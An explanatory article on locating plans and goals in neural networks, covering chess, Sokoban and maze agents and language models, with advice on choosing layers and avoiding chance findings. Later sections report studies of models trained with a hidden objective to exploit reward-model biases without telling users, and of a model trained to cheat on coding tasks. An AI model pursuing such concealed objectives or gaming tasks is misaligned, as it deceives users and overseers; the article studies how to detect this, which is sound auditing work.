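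Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered the next-to-last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. So the late layers probably favour safe moves, which is usually sensible but sometimes wrong. Finding a plan in the middle of a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

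### Plans that develop over time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied an agent called DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It keeps its internal state from one run to the next, so it can continue working on a plan while it plays.

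*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a probe that predicts, for every square, the direction in which the agent will push a box. When the researchers edited the activations to change the probe's prediction, the agent's later pushes changed too. The agent could also revise its plan. In one level, the probe first predicted that a box would go down and right, but the agent later chose a different route. The researchers found no sign that the agent represents several plans at once and compares them.

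*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes in more detail how the network stores its plan. Many of the network's channels, which each hold one number per square, directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later. The paper also cites an earlier finding that the agent solved 4.7 per cent more levels when it received the first picture of the level ten times. This gave it extra time to process the position, because it ran through the same three layers 30 times instead of three.

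The clearest contrast between layers and time comes from DRC(1,9), an agent whose only layer runs nine times before each move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers gave it five thinking steps before it had to act, or 45 runs of the layer, and used probes to follow its planned movements and pushes. The agent seemed to refine its plan from run to run. It has no later layers to examine, but if depth counts every time a layer runs, its plan did improve with depth, as one would expect if planning takes many steps of computation. The gradual improvement also resembles the refinement view, with the same layer repeatedly correcting a shared state.

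### Choosing the position before the layer

In Ma and Rui's prompts for Gemma-3-27B, a comma stands between the last word of the first line and the newline. Copying the comma's activation had almost no effect in any layer, whereas copying the newline's often changed the rhyme. A researcher who tested only the comma, even in all 62 layers, could have concluded that the model had no plan. The newline is a reasonable place for a plan because it is the first token at which the model has read the whole line and the last before it starts the next.

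Position also explains why the last layers are a poor place to look for plans about later words. The layer-skipping experiments on Llama showed that what late layers add at one token has almost no effect on later tokens. The last layers could still contain a plan, but the model would have little or no opportunity to use it.

Once researchers were looking at the right token position, depth did help locate the plan. At the newline in Gemma-3-27B, copying the activation has little effect until the heads in layers 28 and 30 have moved the rhyme there. In Leela, the third move's square matters most around layer 10, before the head in layer 12 moves the information to the first move's square. Both plans are therefore most influential at relative depths of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, after the information they depend on has arrived and before the network turns them into an output. This fits the mid-peak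 view, and it also fits the weakest version of the hierarchy view if the hierarchy ends before the output. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, however, researchers would not have found a plan in use at any layer at the newline, because the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line.

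## Where goals have been found, and how to choose the layers to search

A goal steers behaviour across situations, so it lasts longer than a plan to end a line with "rabbit", which is finished when the line ends. A network with the goal of reaching cheese should head for the cheese in every maze, and changing its representation of the cheese's location should change its route.

### The argument for searching late

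The argument for searching late layers is that a network must represent a thing before it can have a goal about it. *Value Formation*, a theoretical essay on how agents acquire values, defines a goal as one element of the agent's world model paired with the value the agent tries to give it. For example, an agent that wants a door to be open needs a representation of the door. Computing that representation from the input takes some layers, so the goal can appear only after them.

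*High-level interpretability*, a research agenda from 2023, applies similar reasoning to real networks. It defines an objective as the criterion an agent uses to select actions that lead to its target. It predicts that this criterion will be in the middle or later layers, because early layers are more likely to handle perception.

As with plans, the network still needs some layers to turn its choice into an output, so the argument isn't a reason to search the very last layers.

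The agenda's researchers tested their prediction on three maze networks with the same design. One went to the cheese, one went to the top-right corner, and one was untrained. In the middle and later layers, probes could read the cheese's location better in the cheese-seeking network than in the other two. The cheese-seeking network ignored red gems, and probes could read the gems' location about as well in it as in the untrained network.

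These results fit the prediction, but the probes can't distinguish a network that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both must encode the cheese's location. They also couldn't identify the goal of going to the top-right corner, because all the networks encoded the corner's location. The researchers call their rule about layers "far too coarse" for more complicated models.

### Where else a goal could be

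The argument applies only to the part of a goal that depends on the input. A thermostat has to measure the temperature of the room, but its setting is fixed in advance. Similarly, a network's preference for cheese could lie entirely in the weights that connect "cheese is here" to "go here", with no activation that represents the preference. A probe couldn't find such a preference by comparing inputs, because the preference would be the same for all of them. To find it, researchers would have to compare networks with different goals.

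A language model can also receive its goal in the prompt. If a user writes "reach the square marked G", some information about the goal is available before the first layer, but later layers still have to determine which square that is and which move leads there.

*Trying to isolate objectives*, a report on an unsuccessful experiment, raises further possibilities. A network might contain only a pointer to something in its environment that specifies what to pursue. It might have many separate habits, each triggered by certain situations, and no overall objective. Or its objective might be spread thinly over all its weights.

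The experiment looked for an objective in the weights directly. The researcher trained a network on one reward until it knew its environment well, then trained it further on a different reward. If the second round mainly changed the objective, reversing that change should make the network avoid the second reward. The new weights were

θ_new = θ_A − (θ_B − θ_A),

where θ_A and θ_B are the weights after the first and second rounds. Because this edit also damaged the network's skills, the researcher briefly retrained it on the first reward. It showed no sign of avoiding the second. The second round had probably changed the network's skills and knowledge as well as any objective, and reversing a change in weights needn't reverse its effect on behaviour. The failure therefore says little about whether the objective had a particular location.

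### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected a network by editing its representation of a goal. The network has 15 convolutional layers and learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

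A simple statistical model using three distances in each maze predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, and to be more likely to pursue the cheese when it looks close.

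About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 that were active at the cheese's location. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at a fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

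The researchers could also give the network a false location. They set one activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that point in the network, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they calculated

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of each correct move on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. This difference is larger than it looks. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3 per cent chance of going straight to the square, and 0.695 means 2.6 per cent. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also get the cheese's location in ways that the researchers didn't find.

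One objection is that the 11 channels represent a belief about where the cheese is, not a desire to reach it. The edits can't settle this, because a network that avoided cheese could have the same channels, and editing them would make it move away from the false location. The attraction to cheese probably depends on how later layers use the channels, so the channels are only part of the goal, although they are the part researchers can most easily read and change.

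The goal of reaching the corner was harder to find, perhaps because the corner never moves, so the network doesn't need to locate it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer of the same network indicate a direction, such as "go up". When the cheese was outside the region used in training, these channels often indicated the way to the corner. Searching only that layer would show which way the agent was about to go, but not necessarily what it was heading for.

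### An agent with four targets

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, compares the layers of a smaller network. The network's agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. Probes predicted the agent's current target and the direction it should move in. In the table, "conv" marks convolutional layers and "fc" marks the fully connected layers that follow.

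| Correctly identified (%) | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
| Direction | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

The target is easiest to read at conv3a and becomes harder to read as the network computes a direction, as the mid-peak view would predict for a goal. In the layers the thesis examined most closely, the same channels represented all four targets through different levels of activity, so a search for one dedicated channel per target would have failed.

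Steering did not always work best in the layers where probes were most accurate. The thesis describes a maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any of the four items. Without steering, it took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding the same number to every activation in conv4a could make it take the green key first in 94 per cent of trials. But steering it to the gem worked best at conv1a, where it succeeded 50 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent at conv2a and 3 per cent at conv4a. A researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy would have ruled out conv1a, because the probe did no better than guessing there.

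Individual channels in conv1a could detect particular keys with over 90 per cent accuracy, so the layer contained relevant information, but it may not yet have combined it to identify the current target. The 50 per cent figure is also the best result from a range of added values, some of which may put the network into states that never occur in normal play. A more natural intervention was to set activations to zero in some parts of the grid. The agent then avoided those parts of the maze, although nothing blocked its way.

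A goal that a probe can find may still be hard to change. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studied a transformer with five million parameters that plays a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Attempts to redirect the agent by editing goal representations found with probes had little success.

### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B a goal in its prompt. The model was given a grid written as text, with one token per square, and had to move to the square marked G. It reasoned in writing before each move.

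The researchers trained probes on layers 7, 15 and 23, using the last few tokens before the reasoning began. Each probe took an activation and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether that square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11×11 grids, probes that were small neural networks reached 75.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 39.1 per cent for linear probes. A study that used only linear probes would have greatly underestimated what the model represented.

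Information about the goal was already present at layer 7. The probe located the agent and the goal more precisely at layer 15, and its overall accuracy fell again by layer 23. Even at layer 15, the probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. Only three layers were tested, so accuracy could peak some distance from layer 15.

Token position also mattered. After the model had written its reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while a separate probe's accuracy at identifying the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Sequences of five or more moves were better predicted from activations before the reasoning. A search for the goal should therefore include tokens from before the model commits to an action.

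Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model used the information the probes had found. They took pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that different moves were correct, and copied activations from one to the other. Copying at any one of the three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying at all layers at once did change it, but only if the researchers copied activations at the grid's tokens or just before the model answered.

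The researchers reasonably conclude that no single layer they tested controls the choice, but the 456 attempts were spread across four sets of tokens at three layers. If they were evenly divided, each combination had 38 attempts, and no successes in 38 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8 per cent. Copying several neighbouring layers together might still change the choice. In Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments, replacing five attention heads together had a measurable effect, although replacing one did not.

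Something other than its instructions also seemed to influence the model's behaviour. When a grid contained a useless key, the model still collected it in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A probe for the goal in the prompt wouldn't detect this tendency.

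### Goals that training put there

A goal that comes from training is harder to look for, because the prompt may give no hint of it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked other teams to investigate it. The model learned that the systems that score AI responses have biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Its objective was to satisfy these biases without telling the user.

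*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines this model with the Jacobian lens. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among the lens's top 25 tokens in the middle layers. They appeared even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens detected neither word at the same positions, so researchers who relied on it could have missed this evidence of the objective.

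The researchers added up the counts over the whole middle region, so the result doesn't point to a particular layer. The counts also can't show that these concepts cause the model to add chocolate to a recipe. The concepts might only reflect what the model learned about reward systems.

The same doubt applies to a second model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it received an ordinary request to write a program that checks credit-card numbers, the lens detected "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at relative depths of 0.62 to 0.75. But similar words had already appeared earlier in training, after the model was trained on documents about cheating and before it was rewarded for cheating. Some of the signal may therefore come from what the model learned about cheating rather than from an intention to cheat.

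The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. It was weaker on average over the first 20 tokens of the model's own reply, and there was no signal on prompts that didn't involve coding.

Another of the paper's experiments provides causal evidence. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They didn't train it to behave differently during the task itself, but its behaviour improved even without interruptions. After this training, words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the lens during these tasks. When the researchers removed the directions for 63 related words, the model's score on a test of deception rose from 0.05 to 0.23. This reversed only part of the improvement, so these representations influenced the model's behaviour,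 but something else must have contributed too.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens could miss a harmful behaviour if training had rewarded it thousands of times, because the model might then carry it out almost automatically. They base this on other near-automatic tasks, such as continuing a Spanish passage in Spanish, which did not depend on the concepts that the lens reads. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a goal is absent, especially in the early layers, where the lens may not work.

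### Personas, deception and whole turns

A persona or a deceptive intention can affect a whole reply, so it isn't obvious which token to examine. One option is to read a single informative token, such as the one that opens the assistant's turn. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a character other than itself, the Jacobian lens often detected "disclaimer" and "fictional" at that token.

Another option is to average the activations over the whole turn, as earlier work did to find directions for personas. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a preliminary test of this with two sparse autoencoders, one trained on single-token activations and the other on turn averages, both from the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active single-token features were about numbers and arithmetic,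 while the most active feature for the turn was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

In 77 per cent of cases, another language model preferred the averaged features to the single-token features as a complete description of a turn. But it picked the right turn from ten 95 per cent of the time with the single-token features, and 74 per cent with the averaged ones. Both autoencoders used the same layer, so the test can't show which layer is best for personas or deception.

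Averaging over a turn helps detect a goal that is active throughout but can hide one that is active only briefly. If a turn has 400 tokens, each with independent random noise, averaging reduces the noise by a factor of √400, or 20. A steady signal keeps its full strength, so it stands out 20 times more clearly. But a signal at a single token, such as a rhyme plan stored at one newline, shrinks by a factor of 400, so it stands out 20 times less and would almost certainly disappear.

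### How the best layer can be best by luck

Choosing the layer with the highest score creates a further problem. Suppose researchers test a probe for deception on 100 replies, half of them deceptive, at each of 80 layers. If no layer contains any relevant information, each probe is guessing, and its accuracy will average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. If the 80 results are independent, the highest will on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, which is 62 per cent. There is a 90 per cent chance that at least one layer will score 60 or more. The researchers could easily report that deception is represented at layer 47, say, when it isn't represented anywhere.

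In real networks this effect is smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to make the same mistakes. If the 80 layers behaved like ten independent ones, the best would score about 58 per cent by chance. Searching more token positions makes the problem worse. With ten independent positions at each of 80 independent layers, the best of the 800 results would score about 66 per cent by chance.

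The simplest solution is to choose the layer and position using one set of replies and measure accuracy on another. In the example, the chosen layer would then score about 50 per cent on average. If there is too little data for this, researchers can shuffle the labels many times, repeating the entire search and recording the best score after each shuffle. These scores show how high the best score can be by chance in that network, taking into account the similarity between its layers.

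A researcher who tries interventions at many layers and strengths and reports the most successful combination will also tend to overestimate its effect. Mini and colleagues adjusted the strength of their single-activation edit on one maze, then used it on others.

### How to search for a goal

Suppose researchers suspect that someone has trained an 80-layer language model to promote bottled water. They should start with a comparison model that lacks this training, since a constant goal may look the same on every prompt. They should then examine every layer at several positions, including the end of the prompt, the first token of the reply and the average over the whole reply. The middle layers are a sensible place to begin if computing time is short, but the best layer for reading a target may not be the best one for changing it, as with the agent that had four targets.

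The data for choosing a layer should also cover different subjects from the data for the final test. If researchers choose a layer using recipes and then test it on more recipes, they may have found a representation of cooking rather than a goal. Testing it on questions about travel or exercise would be better, because a goal should have an effect across situations.

Next, they should remove or change the representation and see whether the model still promotes bottled water, using an equally large change in a random direction as a control. If changing one layer has no effect, they should try bands of neighbouring layers, then all layers at once, because other layers may carry the same information. The all-layer test is the least informative about location, but it can show whether the information matters at all.

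The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how often it would have found a goal that was there. Researchers can estimate this by training several copies of the model to have known goals and running the same search on each. Suppose they initially think there is an even chance that the model has the goal, and the search never gives a false alarm. Finding nothing then lowers the probability to about 9 per cent if the search detects nine out of ten implanted goals, but only to about 41 per cent if it detects three out of ten. Even 9 per cent could be too low, because a goal that a model acquires during ordinary training may be harder to detect than an implanted one.
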